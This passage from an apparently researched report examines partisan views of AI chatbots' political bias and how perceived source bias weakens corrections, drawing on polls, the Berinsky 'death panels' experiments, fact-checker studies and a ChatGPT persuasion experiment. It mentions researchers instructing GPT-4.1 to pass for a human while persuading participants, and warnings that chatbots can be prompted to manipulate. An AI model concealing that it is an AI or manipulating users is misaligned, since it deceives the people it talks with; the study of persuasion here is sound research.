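| Power 107 | Trust AI for accurate and unbiased political information | 39% | 34% |
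| Rainie and Husser | AI's political answers are mostly biased against Republicans | 36% | 15% |
| Rainie and Husser | AI's political answers are mostly biased against Democrats | 23% | 14% |

In the first four rows, Republicans are the friendlier party. In the last two, from 2024, they are the more suspicious one.

### The companies' reputations

The Axios Harris Poll also scores individual companies. Between February 13 and March 3, 2026, 18,523 adults each rated two companies they knew on six dimensions of reputation. OpenAI scored 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from a gap of 1 point in 2024. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok. Anthropic had a gap of 1 point and ranked 15th of 100 companies overall, while OpenAI ranked 68th.

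About 325 people rated each company, so the score for each party comes from a small group. If 120 of them were Republicans and 120 were Democrats, and individual ratings had a standard deviation of 20 points, the sampling error on the difference between the parties would be about 5 points in either direction. OpenAI's 12-point gap would be well outside that range, but with a gap of only 1 point for Anthropic, either party could easily have a modest preference for the company. Harris finished collecting the ratings in early March, possibly before many people had heard about Anthropic's dispute with the government.

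Harris's chief executive, John Gerzema, told Axios that Big Tech had looked "more left, more progressive" for a decade, but that the AI firms, except Anthropic, had "all shifted to the right". He based this on which party thinks better of each company. The reputation scores don't measure whether people believe that OpenAI favours Republicans, and Harris mentions other reasons for the gap, including Democrats' fears about jobs and concentrated economic power. The poll also can't show whether Anthropic's image has moved, because it first included the company in 2026.

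The Washington Times went further, claiming that Democrats have "almost no favorable view" of AI companies. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 35% of Democrats whose opinion of AI had improved over the past year.

Pew's results suggest that part of the change depends on who is in the White House. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and about 54% of Democrats lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By 2026 the figures were 61% and 74%, making Democrats the less confident party. The parties' views of the companies had also diverged, whereas Pew found no meaningful difference in 2024. These shifts had little to do with who uses chatbots, since 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats do.

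Republicans are only relatively friendly to AI. In Pew's survey, 19% of them expected it to have a positive effect on society, about half the share who expected a negative one. An NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, which ended on March 3, found that 26% viewed AI favourably and 46% unfavourably. Only Iran was less popular among the subjects on the poll's list, according to The Washington Times (2026). Party may not be the main dividing line in views of AI. In December 2025, *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) found the biggest differences between men and women and between age groups.

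### Trust in accuracy

The Center Square's question combines trust in AI's accuracy with trust in its neutrality, so a voter who doesn't trust AI to be "accurate and unbiased" might think it makes things up, favours one party, or both. Overall, 57% of voters had little or no trust. The party figures in the table appear in the original report as trust "a great deal", but they probably include people who gave a milder answer. Otherwise nearly everyone who trusted AI at all would have had to choose the strongest option.

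Change Research asked about accuracy alone. In its May 2026 poll of 1,892 registered voters, 14% thought AI tools gave more accurate information about political candidates than the candidates did, and 36% thought the reverse. Another 36% considered neither accurate, according to Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026). These results are better evidence of the low reputation of AI and politicians than of perceived partisan bias.

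People also seem to be wary of political advice from chatbots in general. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a March 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, found that 59% of Republicans and 63% of Democrats were uncomfortable using a chatbot to help them choose a candidate. Yet 24% of all adults said they used chatbots to check something they had seen online or heard from someone.

### The missing poll on bias

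There doesn't seem to be a good national poll from 2025 or 2026 that names a chatbot and asks whether it is biased and in which direction. The control group in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment on ChatGPT provides some evidence, but it can't replace regular polling on several chatbots. Pollsters may also have asked the question without publishing the answers, since Pew Research Center (2026) notes that its published questions come from a larger survey.

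Rainie and Husser's 2024 poll comes closest, although its questions were about "AI systems" in general. Respondents said whether the systems' answers on politics and policy were mostly fair to, or mostly biased against, the views and experiences of several groups. Republicans and Democrats were separate items, so someone who thought AI was unfair to everyone could say it was biased against both parties.

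That may be why Republicans were more likely than Democrats to see bias against either party. But 36% of Republicans saw bias against their own party, while 23% saw bias against Democrats, which suggests that they perceived a slant against Republicans as well as having a general distrust. Democrats saw bias against each party about equally often, with 15% seeing it against Republicans and 14% against Democrats.

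Most people in both parties said they were not sure. Only 23% of adults had used a chatbot at the time, and these users were more likely than others to call the answers fair. Since then, chatbot use has grown greatly, Trump has returned to office, and both campaigns against the AI companies have given people new reasons to form an opinion. The 2024 figures are a useful starting point, but they could be badly wrong for 2026.

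### When the owner and the answers point in opposite directions

By 2026, OpenAI had a better reputation among Republicans than among Democrats, although blind raters had judged its models' answers to lean left. These findings are compatible because Republicans and Democrats were judging the company, while the raters were judging its models' answers. Someone deciding whether to believe a correction from ChatGPT might take either finding as a clue to its political leaning, but the first suggests that it leans right and the second that it leans left.

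The earlier worked example shows how much could depend on which clue people use. A Democrat is 70% sure of a claim that Democrats favour, and ChatGPT says it is false. If she judges ChatGPT by its left-leaning answers, she may see almost no risk of bias against the claim, and her belief falls to 21%. If she judges it by Brockman's donation and puts the risk at one in four, her belief falls only to 45%. For a Republican with a claim that Republicans favour, the numbers are reversed, so his belief falls further if he judges ChatGPT by Brockman's donation than if he judges it by its past answers.

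Polls on reputation can't show whether people judge a chatbot more by its answers or by its owner. The answers seem the better guide to its politics, since a donation by OpenAI's president has no obvious effect on what ChatGPT writes about taxes. But Musk has publicly promised to change Grok's politics, so users have more reason to treat his views as evidence about its answers. People who have never used either chatbot can judge only by the owner and the news coverage.

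## Corrections from human sources with a known party or a distrusted name

Politicians and fact-checkers are simpler test cases for perceived allegiance than AI assistants, because a politician's party is known, while people can disagree about whether ChatGPT is on the left or the right. Researchers were studying politicians and fact-checkers long before chatbots became common. The results of those studies supply the predictions to test on AI, although some of them conflict.

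### A senator's word on "death panels"

In August 2009 Sarah Palin, the former Republican candidate for vice president, wrote on Facebook that Barack Obama's health care plan would make sick and elderly people stand before a "death panel" of bureaucrats. The plan would actually have Medicare pay doctors to advise patients who wanted it about matters such as living wills and hospice care. In July 2010, four months after Congress had passed the reform, a third of Americans still believed the rumour.

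In *Rumors and Health Care Reform*, Berinsky (2015) tested who could best correct a rumour about the reform plan. In May 2010 he randomly assigned 1,701 American adults to read one of four versions of a news article, or no article. One version contained only the rumour, with quotes from two opponents of the plan. Another added a correction from the American Medical Association (AMA) and AARP, which lobbies for older people. The other two included all of this and also quoted a politician. The Republican senator John Isakson called the rumour "nuts" in one, and the Democratic congressman Earl Blumenauer called it "a blatant lie" in the other.

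Participants then said whether the reform required elderly patients to meet officials to discuss end-of-life options, including euthanasia. Berinsky counted the people who firmly rejected the rumour, so "not sure" counted as a failure. He focused on the 55% of participants who passed two attention tests, because someone skimming the article could easily miss the politician's name at the end. The party figures below come from his supplement, *Appendices for Rumors and Health Care Reform*.

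| What attentive participants read | All who rejected the rumour | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| No article | 57% | 68% | 50% |
| Rumour only | 46% | 67% | 25% |
| Rumour, AMA and AARP | 60% | 68% | 39% |
| Rumour, AMA, AARP and the Republican | 69% | 85% | 61% |
| Rumour, AMA, AARP and the Democrat | 60% | 78% | 49% |

Isakson's version of the correction did best in both parties. Among Republicans, it did significantly better than both Blumenauer's version and the one without a politician. Republicans who read Blumenauer's version still rejected the rumour about twice as often as those who read the rumour alone, though this only brought them back to the level of people who had read nothing.

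### Why speaking against one's own side persuades

As a Republican senator, Isakson had good reason to let the rumour spread, because it hurt Obama's plan. If the plan really had set up death panels, he would almost certainly have said so, so his denial is hard to explain unless the rumour was false. Blumenauer, who wrote the provision, could be expected to deny the rumour whether or not it was true, so his denial gives readers much less information. In the terms of the earlier Bayesian example, Isakson's denial has the higher likelihood ratio.

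Berinsky takes this argument from a formal model that the political scientist Randall Calvert published in 1985. In the model, a decision-maker has an adviser who is known to strongly prefer some policy. The decision-maker learns almost nothing from the adviser's support for that policy, since it was expected, but an unexpected rejection can be enough to change the decision-maker's mind. In this respect, a biased adviser can be more useful than a neutral one.

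The Republicans' results can't show whether this explanation is right. Isakson was speaking against his party's interest, but they may simply have followed him as a fellow Republican. The Democrats' results are more informative because party loyalty should have made them prefer Blumenauer. They did slightly better with Isakson on the euthanasia question (85% to 78%), though that difference could be chance. On a second question, which asked about "death panels" by name, 86% rejected the rumour after reading Isakson's version and 67% after reading Blumenauer's, a statistically significant difference.

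### How far to trust the senator's advantage

The same second question gave a less favourable result among Republicans, 44% of whom rejected the rumour after reading either politician's version. Only about 67 attentive Republicans read each version, so each group's percentage has a sampling error of about ±12 points. When Berinsky included the inattentive participants, Isakson's advantage almost disappeared. On the euthanasia question, 58% of the full sample rejected the rumour after Isakson's version, 57% after the one with only the AMA and AARP, and 54% after Blumenauer's.

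Isakson was also speaking only partly against his own interest. Readers learned from the article that he had co-sponsored a similar bill in the previous Congress, so he was contradicting his party but defending an idea he had supported.

The comparison with a neutral source is weaker still. Isakson's quote was added to the AMA and AARP statements, so his readers got more correction as well as a different corrector. Many Republicans also didn't see AARP as neutral. In a 2009 survey that Berinsky cites, 43% of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence in AARP's recommendations on health care, compared with 69% of Democrats. The parties' confidence in the AMA was nearly equal. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a friendly politician can outperform a hostile one than that a friendly politician can outperform a source both parties consider neutral.

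Berinsky ran two more experiments that year, using Isakson as the only politician. In July, 47% of people rejected the rumour after reading it together with the correction, the same as in the group that read nothing. Among Republicans the figures were 27% and 28%. In October, with nearly the same article, 60% rejected the rumour, compared with 48% of those who read the rumour alone. These experiments didn't vary the politician's party, so they can't test the against-interest effect, but they show that a correction can fail even when its source is well chosen.

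The corrections' effect also faded. Berinsky questioned 699 of the attentive participants again about a week after the May experiment. The share of Isakson's readers who rejected the rumour had fallen from 68% to 58%, about the same share as among people who had read no article. Berinsky's explanation is that an article has to repeat a rumour to deny it, and people tend to believe claims that feel familiar. By this account, repeating the rumour weakens even a trusted source's correction.

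In a later experiment, Swire, Berinsky and others (2017) attributed corrections of Donald Trump's statements to Democrats, Republicans or a non-partisan fact-checking website, and found little benefit from an unexpected source. *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the source made no significant difference to Democrats or to Trump's Republican supporters, but that Republicans who didn't support him changed their beliefs most when the correction came from Republicans. Lee and colleagues object that a fact-checking website differs from a political party in expertise as well as allegiance, so the experiment didn't separate the two. The result may also be weak because "Republicans" is a vague source, whereas Isakson was a named senator whom his party could hold responsible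 for what he said.

### Fact-checkers whom Republicans distrust

Corrections from politicians like Isakson are uncommon. Berinsky examined 52 television news stories about death panels from 2009 to 2012 and found a Republican correcting the rumour in only 10% of them. Most people are more likely to see a correction from a journalist or a professional fact-checker, who claims not to take sides.

Many Republicans don't accept that claim. Walker and Gottfried (2019), in *Republicans far more likely than Democrats to say fact-checkers tend to favor one side*, describe a Pew Research Center survey from February and March 2019 in which Americans as a whole were evenly divided. Half thought that fact-checkers dealt fairly with all sides and 48% thought that they favoured one side. Political Wire's *Most Republicans Say Fact Checkers Are Biased* (2019) gives the breakdown by party:

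| | Favour one side | Deal fairly with all sides |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 70% | 28% |
| Independents | 47% | 51% |
| Democrats | 29% | 69% |

These answers don't show which side people had in mind, though Republicans presumably meant that fact-checkers were biased against Republicans. The same divide appeared when Pew asked in 2020 about social media companies labelling elected officials' posts as inaccurate or misleading. According to Roll Call's *Republicans dislike social media fact-checking, Democrats welcome it, survey says* (2020), 73% of Democrats approved and 71% of Republicans disapproved.

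People may judge fact-checkers in general more harshly than they judge a particular fact-check. In the experiment reported in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, supporters of Trump and of Joe Biden rated their trust in individual fact-checks on a scale from 0 to 1. Trump's supporters gave an average of 0.56 and Biden's gave 0.64, a much smaller gap than one might expect from Pew's figures.

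Cameron Martel and David Rand of MIT tested directly whether distrust makes people ignore fact-checkers. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024) summarises their work. They first asked 1,000 people eight questions about their trust in fact-checkers, including how often fact-checkers could be trusted to check the news fairly. People further to the right trusted fact-checkers less. The gap between the parties was larger among people who knew more about the news, thought more analytically and had better web skills, so ignorance of what fact-checkers do is unlikely to explain the gap.

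Martel and Rand then ran 21 experiments with 14,133 Americans in 2021 and 2022. Each person saw 12 to 36 headlines, some true and some false, and either rated their accuracy (ten experiments) or said how likely they were to share them (eleven). A randomly chosen group saw warning labels from fact-checkers on most of the false headlines, and the rest saw no labels.

| Reduction caused by the labels | All participants | Participants with low trust in fact-checkers |
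|---|---|---|
| Belief in labelled false headlines | 27.6% | 12.9% |
| Willingness to share them | 24.6% | 16.7% |

Among people who distrusted fact-checkers, the labels lost about half of their effect on belief and about a third of their effect on sharing. However, Martel and Rand couldn't assign trust at random. People with low trust also tend to be more conservative and may differ in other ways that make them harder to persuade, so distrust itself may explain only part of the loss.

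Martel and Rand suggest five possible reasons why people act on warnings from sources they distrust, some of which would carry over to chatbots better than others. These include worry about the embarrassment of sharing something that carries a warning, which is less of a concern in a private conversation with a chatbot. Some Republicans may say they distrust fact-checkers mainly to show which side they are on. If so, complaints about "woke AI" could also overstate how much people will discount a chatbot's corrections. A label may prompt people to look harder at a headline and find the problem themselves, and a chatbot could easily have this effect too. Or people may keep their general doubts about fact-checkers and still see that a particular headline is false.

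The remaining suggestion is that people trust fact-checkers' competence but object to how they choose what to check. A Republican could believe every verdict and still think the fact-checker unfair for examining mostly Republican claims. This complaint doesn't apply when a user chooses which claim to ask a chatbot about. Someone who calls the chatbot biased is then more likely to doubt the answer itself, so perceived bias might reduce the credibility of a chatbot's corrections more than that of a fact-checker's.

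### Fact-checkers that announce their bias

Martel and Rand's labels weren't tied to one party. In April 2024, Lee and colleagues tested two invented, openly partisan fact-checkers on 216 Americans, 110 of them liberal and 106 conservative. One group read that the "Blue Fact-Checker" leaned liberal and often labelled conservative politicians' statements false. Another read the reverse about the "Red Fact-Checker". A third group had no fact-checker.

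Everyone rated the accuracy of six real and six fake headlines on a scale from 1 to 7. For the two groups with a fact-checker, the fake headlines carried a warning and a short explanation. The text was the same under both names, so only the stated allegiance differed. These were the average ratings of the fake headlines:

| Fake headline | No fact-checker | Fact-checker on the reader's side | Fact-checker on the opposite side |
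|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the reader's side | 4.24 | 2.64 | 2.81 |
| Favours the opposite side | 2.38 | 2.05 | 1.81 |

For headlines that flattered the reader's own side, both fact-checkers produced a large drop. The opposing fact-checker did slightly worse overall and slightly better among liberals, but neither difference was statistically significant.

In the second row, the against-interest case is the opposing fact-checker correcting a headline that favours its own camp. Readers rated these headlines 1.81, the only rating in the row significantly below the 2.38 given with no fact-checker. Most of the evidence came from conservatives, who rated pro-liberal fake headlines 1.73 after the Blue Fact-Checker's warnings and 2.45 without any. The result fits sound reasoning about a biased source better than it fits identity protection. But the two fact-checkers in that row didn't differ significantly,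 and readers who already disbelieve a headline have little room to lower their rating.

The experiment was also too small to rule out that perceived bias considerably weakens corrections. The own-side fact-checker lowered ratings of flattering headlines by 1.60 points, and the opposing one lowered them by 1.43, or 11% less. Each group contained about 70 people. If individual average ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the difference of 0.17 would have a margin of error of about 0.40, so the true reduction in effect could be around a third. An experiment of this size could easily miss a loss as large as the 28% that DiGiuseppe and Robison found with ChatGPT.

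The study also had no neutral fact-checker, so it can't show whether an announced bias makes corrections less effective than perceived neutrality does. Participants had known the Blue and Red Fact-Checkers for only a few minutes and had no old grievances against them. Each person saw only three fake headlines per side, and Lee and colleagues measured beliefs immediately, without checking whether the corrections lasted.

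### Whether corrections backfire

A correction backfires if it makes people believe the false claim more strongly. In the best-known example, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported in 2010 that some conservatives became more convinced that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction after reading that it hadn't. Nyhan, Reifler and Peter Ubel later found something similar with the death panels rumour. According to their summary, reproduced in Washington Monthly's *Death Panels and the Challenges of Correcting Political Misperceptions* (2013), a correction reduced belief in the rumour among people who disliked Sarah Palin and among her supporters who knew little about politics, but it backfired among her politically knowledgeable supporters.

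Later researchers have mostly failed to find such effects. Lee and colleagues cite several of these studies, including a 2020 review by Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer. The review concluded that backfire is not robust and that fact-checks rarely increase belief in a false claim across a whole group. Martel and Rand studied people who distrusted fact-checkers, among whom backfire seemed most likely, and found a smaller benefit instead. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, neither partisan fact-checker raised belief in the fake headlines.

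Berinsky's experiments contain a possible exception of a different kind. In May, support for Obama's reform was lower among attentive readers of Blumenauer's correction (37%) than among readers of Isakson's (48%), even though Blumenauer hadn't made people more likely to believe the rumour. A partisan corrector might therefore succeed in correcting a rumour and still turn people against the policy. This is only one result, and oddly the drop didn't occur among Republicans, whose support was already very low.

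### What these results predict for AI

Three of these studies allow a rough estimate of how much of a correction's effect is lost when people distrust the source or see it as hostile. In the Berinsky rows, the effect is the increase in the share of attentive Republicans who rejected the rumour, compared with those who read the rumour alone.

| Study and outcome | More favourable case | Less favourable case | Attenuation |
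|---|---|---|---|
| Martel and Rand, belief | All participants: 27.6% | Low trust: 12.9% | 53% |
| Martel and Rand, sharing | All participants: 24.6% | Low trust: 16.7% | 32% |
| Berinsky, euthanasia question | Republican senator: 36 points | Democratic congressman: 24 points | 33% |
| Berinsky's appendices, "death panels" question | Republican senator: 24 points | Democratic congressman: 24 points | 0% |
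| Lee and colleagues, flattering fake headlines | Own side: 1.60 points | Opposite side: 1.43 points | 11% |

If chatbots resemble human correctors, perceived hostility should usually weaken their corrections but seldom cancel them. Estimates of this loss vary widely, and Berinsky's probably understate it because people who read Blumenauer's correction also saw those from the AMA and AARP. The main evidence that a correction can have no effect or backfire comes from Palin's knowledgeable supporters, though later research makes that result look unusual.

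A second prediction is that a friendly source correcting its own side may do better than a neutral one. The evidence for this is much thinner. It depends heavily on Isakson's results among attentive readers, and the 2017 experiment on Trump's statements mostly contradicts the prediction. But a source may not benefit from calling itself neutral. Lee and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Morris, Morris and Francia in which fact-checks from a non-partisan source persuaded conservatives less than liberals. Morris and colleagues suggested that the two groups might differ in how much they trust institutions that present themselves as non-partisan.

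Isakson risked angering his colleagues and voters by contradicting Palin, and readers knew this. The Red and Blue Fact-Checkers had nothing comparable to lose, and readers gave almost no extra credit to the one on their own side when it corrected a headline they liked. A chatbot has no seat to lose either, so correcting its own side may give it an advantage closer to the fact-checkers' 0.17 points than to Isakson's 12 percentage points over his Democratic counterpart.

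## Telling people that ChatGPT is biased against their party

Martel and Rand couldn't randomly assign people to distrust fact-checkers, but researchers can randomly choose who reads that a source is biased. DiGiuseppe and Robison, of Leiden University, did this with ChatGPT as the source and released their results as a preprint in February 2026. An earlier study by Goel and colleagues measured how neutral people thought AI was, but didn't try to change their opinion.

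Each of the 2,144 Americans in the experiment held a belief about economics that most academic economists reject. ChatGPT tried to talk each of them out of it in a conversation. Those who had just read that ChatGPT was biased against their party changed their views by about a quarter less than those who had read nothing.

### The beliefs and the conversation

In *LLMs can Correct Economic Falsehoods When Perceived as Neutral*, suggesting that the model favoured the other party made it less persuasive but still left it with some effect, so neutrality mattered less than the title implies. The experiment grew out of a pilot study with 500 Americans, in which agreement with the mistaken beliefs fell by an average of 0.91 points on a five-point scale. DiGiuseppe and Robison used this figure to plan a main study with a 90% chance of detecting a loss of about a quarter of the effect, which required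 about 500 people in each group.

They ran the main study on the survey platform Prolific between December 17, 2025 and January 4, 2026. It covered six beliefs:

| Belief | Statement closer to economists' view | Party whose position the belief contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| In hard times the government should balance its budget, as a household must | Deficits are a tool for managing the economy | Democratic |
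| Each job an immigrant takes is one fewer for citizens | Immigration can create more jobs for citizens | Democratic |
| Tax cuts pay for themselves | Any extra growth is usually too small, so revenue falls | Democratic |
| Rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing | Rent control makes both worse | Republican |
| Trade deficits are bad because factories shrink and jobs leave | Trade deficits can mean cheaper prices and more investment | Republican |
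| Buying American-made products makes the country wealthier | If they cost more, people get fewer goods for their money | Republican |

The last column gives the researchers' own coding. It looks out of date for trade deficits and buying American, since both beliefs fit Trump's trade policy.

For each topic, participants chose the statement closer to their own view and rated how strongly they agreed with it, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (a great deal). Anyone who chose the mistaken statement and agreed with it at least moderately counted as holding the misconception. In the initial pool of 2,414 people, 93% held at least one misconception. If someone held several, the survey software picked one at random for the conversation.

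Some of the statements mix fact with opinion. A person could accept everything economists say about deficits and still think the government should balance its budget. So ChatGPT was sometimes arguing about policy as well as correcting a factual error, and a participant who didn't change their mind wasn't necessarily being unreasonable.

The chatbot was GPT-4.1, an April 2025 version of the model behind ChatGPT. The researchers instructed it to persuade the participant to adopt the consensus view of academic economists. It could use whatever arguments and tone would work best, but it was never to invent evidence. It wrote two or three paragraphs in each of three rounds and ended with a question in all but the last round. The researchers also told it to try to pass for a human, although participants already knew they would be talking to ChatGPT.

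### What participants read first

Before the conversation, the researchers randomly divided participants into four equal groups.

| Group | What participants saw |
|---|---|
| Control | A waiting screen with no information |
| Undirected warning | A notice that companies try to reduce bias in AI but that no system is perfectly neutral |
| Light warning | A claim that ChatGPT's training material leans towards the other party's side, so its answers may lean that way too |
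| Heavy warning | A firmer version of the light warning, plus facts and a photograph connecting OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with the other party |

In the light warning, Republicans read that the training material included a lot of left-leaning content from mainstream media, academic sources and progressive websites. Democrats read the same about right-leaning content from cable news, X and conservative websites.

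The heavy warning showed members of each party the parts of Altman's real political record that might alarm them. Republicans read that he had once compared Trump to Hitler, had donated $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden and had given money to many other Democrats. They also saw a photograph of him with Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker of the House, at an awards ceremony in 2017. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and had recently criticised their party over economic innovation and the redistribution of wealth. They also saw a photograph of him speaking at the White House with Trump in 2025.

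The facts about Altman were true and the photographs were authentic. The claims about training data were more doubtful, and after the experiment the researchers told participants that research on the direction of AI bias was still inconclusive. Republicans and Democrats were warned about the same model. The warning to Republicans agreed with the blind ratings of chatbot answers from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, while the warning to Democrats contradicted them.

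### How much the warnings weakened the corrections

After the conversation, participants again chose between the two statements and rated their agreement. Those who switched to the economists' statement scored 0, however weakly they agreed with it.

| Group | Average change in agreement with the misconception | Attenuation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | −1.20 | | |
| Light warning | −0.93 | 23% | 9–35% |
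| Heavy warning | −0.86 | 28% | 16–40% |

For the heavy warning, the attenuation is (1.20 − 0.86) / 1.20, or about 28%. To calculate the intervals, DiGiuseppe and Robison drew 2,000 random samples from their data and recalculated the percentage in each.

Even after the heavy warning, the average change was 72% of the control group's, so these people didn't need to see ChatGPT as neutral to learn something from it. In the earlier Bayesian example, suspecting only about a one-in-eight chance of bias would reduce a correction's effect by 28%. But the voter in that example heard only a verdict of "false", while ChatGPT also gave reasons, and people can judge an argument about tax revenue partly on its merits.

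The facts about Altman seem to have added little. The heavy and light groups differed by only 0.07 points, well within sampling error. The researchers had also changed "may cause" to "causes" in the sentence about biased answers, so even this difference might not come from the facts about Altman. Once people have read that ChatGPT learned from the other side's material, they may not care much whom its chief executive supports. The experiment can't show how people would react to the donations alone, which is closer to what the QuitGPT campaign tells them.

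The warnings had a larger effect on complete changes of mind. In the control group, 34.4% of participants went from at least moderate agreement with the misconception to no agreement with it, or chose the economists' statement. In the heavy-warning group, 22.1% did, a relative drop of 36%.

Everyone who changed their mind completely started with a score of at least 2 and ended at 0. These people account for at least 0.69 of the control group's average change of 1.20. The heavy warning reduced the average change by 0.34 points. If the scores of those who changed their minds completely fell by similar amounts in both groups, at least 0.25 of those points were lost because fewer people did so after the warning. So the warning probably worked mainly by stopping some people from changing their minds completely, and much less by making everybody slightly harder to persuade.

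Participants who had read the heavy warning noticed that ChatGPT convinced them less. They rated its arguments 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive than the control group did. They were also less willing to let ChatGPT challenge their opinions again (by 0.20 standard deviations) and trusted AI chatbots slightly less in general (by 0.10).

### The undirected warning

People who read the undirected warning changed their minds almost as much as the control group. The warning reduced the change by an estimated 0.03 points, with a margin of error of about 0.17, so it is unlikely to have weakened the correction's effect by more than about a sixth.

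The undirected warning was also much milder than the partisan ones. Participants read that ChatGPT had learned from diverse material, that its makers had designed it to give balanced answers and that they worked to reduce its biases, which some participants may have found reassuring. The result therefore might not mean that bias matters only when people think it is directed against their party.

A tougher warning can reduce a chatbot's political influence without mentioning a party. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans, who discussed political questions with a chatbot instructed to change their views. Some first read that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, that people can prompt them to manipulate, and that they may present only one side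 of an issue. The warning reduced the change in participants' attitudes by an estimated 48%, with an interval from 37% to 60%.

In their second experiment, Orchinik and Rand warned some participants that the chatbot might be trying to manipulate them, and also told others which way it would argue. The general warning alone reduced attitude change by 3.23 points on a 100-point scale. Adding the direction raised the reduction to only 3.50 points, and the difference was far from significant.

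The 48% isn't directly comparable with the 28% for ChatGPT. Orchinik and Rand studied mostly opinions on disputed issues, and they caution that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs. The 48% also depends on how they combined the results. The average reduction was 2.06 points, and attitudes in the control groups moved by an average of 8.42 points, so by that measure the reduction would be closer to a quarter. That figure is also rough, because the two averages weight the two experiments differently.

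Still, the result makes it harder to attribute the whole 28% to partisanship. The light and heavy warnings gave people a specific reason to expect one-sided answers, and people might have reacted similarly to an equally specific reason unrelated to parties. Researchers could test this with an equally strong warning that ChatGPT's training data overrepresents, say, American and European sources.

### Republicans, Democrats and people who trust AI

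After the conversation, participants rated ChatGPT's political bias on a five-point scale from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. This was a *manipulation check*, a test of whether the warnings had changed how biased participants thought ChatGPT was. Most of the control group had no strong opinion, but Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. Both partisan warnings made people in both parties more likely to think this, and the remaining difference between the parties was not statistically significant.

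If Republicans were already suspicious, the correction would have had less effect on them to begin with, so a warning should have reduced it less. In the earlier Bayesian example, a warning that raises a voter's suspicion to 0.50 reduces the correction's effect by 36 points if the voter suspected nothing before, but by only 12 if the suspicion was already 0.25. The heavy warning did have a somewhat larger effect on Democrats, as this reasoning predicts, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.40). DiGiuseppe and Robison chose their sample size to detect the overall effect, and comparing the parties requires a much larger sample.

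The Republicans' response suggests that another warning could still affect them after years of complaints about "woke AI". The 28% probably understates the full effect of perceived bias, because the control group already included people who suspected ChatGPT, and their suspicion may have weakened the correction even without a warning from the researchers.

The Democrats' response may be more surprising, because readers tend to see the model's answers as left-leaning. Democrats read that the model was biased to the right, and this warning worked at least as well on them as the warning of left-wing bias did on Republicans. A company could therefore make its chatbot's answers more balanced and still lose credibility if enough people hear that the chatbot favors the other side.

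DiGiuseppe and Robison also tested whether the effect of the warnings varied with strength of partisanship, hostility towards the other party, knowledge of the topic or trust in AI. They found no significant differences. The result for partisanship is surprising if people were protecting a group identity, because strong partisans should have been more protective. But small differences between these groups would have been hard to detect.

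The result for trust in AI leaves open the possibility that people with low trust change their minds less, with or without a warning. In a similar experiment, reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo argued against conspiracy theories that participants believed. People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but even among those with minimal trust, the estimated reduction in belief was between 7 and 14 points on a 100-point scale.

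### What people wrote back

People might resist ChatGPT by ignoring it or by arguing with it, and arguing would fit identity-protective cognition better. To see which happened, DiGiuseppe and Robison used the transcripts to measure how much participants wrote, how dismissive they were and how much they argued.

Unlike word count, argumentativeness requires judgment, so the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5 mini two transcripts at a time and asked which human was more argumentative. They paired each transcript with 15 others chosen at random, so an average transcript appeared in about 30 comparisons. This produced roughly 32,000 judgments, and they collected a separate set for dismissiveness.

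A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turned these judgments into a score for each person. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) gives the basic formula. If transcript *i* has strength *a* and transcript *j* has strength *b*, then:

probability that the judge picks *i* over *j* = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

A transcript with a strength of 3 should beat one with a strength of 1 in three comparisons out of four. The computer estimates the strengths that best explain all the judgments, much as a chess rating summarises a player's results against many opponents. Thirty comparisons still leave each person's score quite uncertain, so DiGiuseppe and Robison drew ten plausible scores per person, repeated their analysis with each set and combined the results.

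An AI judge may also prefer whichever text it reads first, a known problem with this method. Since the researchers paired transcripts at random, this preference should add noise to the scores without favouring any of the four groups.

Participants who had read the heavy warning wrote more and argued more than the control group. DiGiuseppe and Robison found little sign that the warnings made people more dismissive or less engaged, which counts against the idea that people mostly used the warning as an excuse to stop listening. They conclude that motivated reasoning best explains the results, with people looking for objections because they didn't want to lose an argument to the other side.

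But people who care only about the truth might also argue more after such a warning. *Source Attributions and Persuasion* (Priester and Petty, 1995) proposed that people don't examine a message closely when they can assume that its source is truthful. Someone who has just read that ChatGPT may be biased can no longer assume this, and has good reason to ask where its figures come from and what it has left out. The AI judge was instructed to count demanding justification as argumentative, along with disputing and making counter-arguments, so careful questioning would raise a person's score just as stubborn resistance would.

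Participants might also argue at greater length because ChatGPT failed to persuade them. Someone it convinces in the first round has little left to dispute and might answer its next question with "that makes sense", while someone who discounts the source and stays unconvinced has two more rounds in which to object. The warning could then lead to more arguing even if nobody was defending their party.

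Druckman and McGrath argue that evidence of motivated reasoning has to show both that a person wants to reach a particular conclusion and that they process information so as to reach it. The transcripts provide some evidence about how people processed ChatGPT's arguments but very little about which conclusions they wanted to reach.

DiGiuseppe and Robison found that the warnings weakened corrections even when the participant's misconception went against their own party's position. These cases are better evidence about motive, because a Democrat who thinks that tax cuts pay for themselves, for example, has no good reason to discount a supposedly right-wing chatbot that denies it.

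This is hard to explain as careful discounting of a biased source. People may have been protecting their identity, or they may have lowered their opinion of ChatGPT as a whole without working out which of its statements the supposed bias would favour. The doubtful coding of the two trade beliefs weakens the evidence further. A Republican who worries about trade deficits agrees with Trump, so a left-leaning chatbot might well be expected to contradict them.

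### The missing comparison groups

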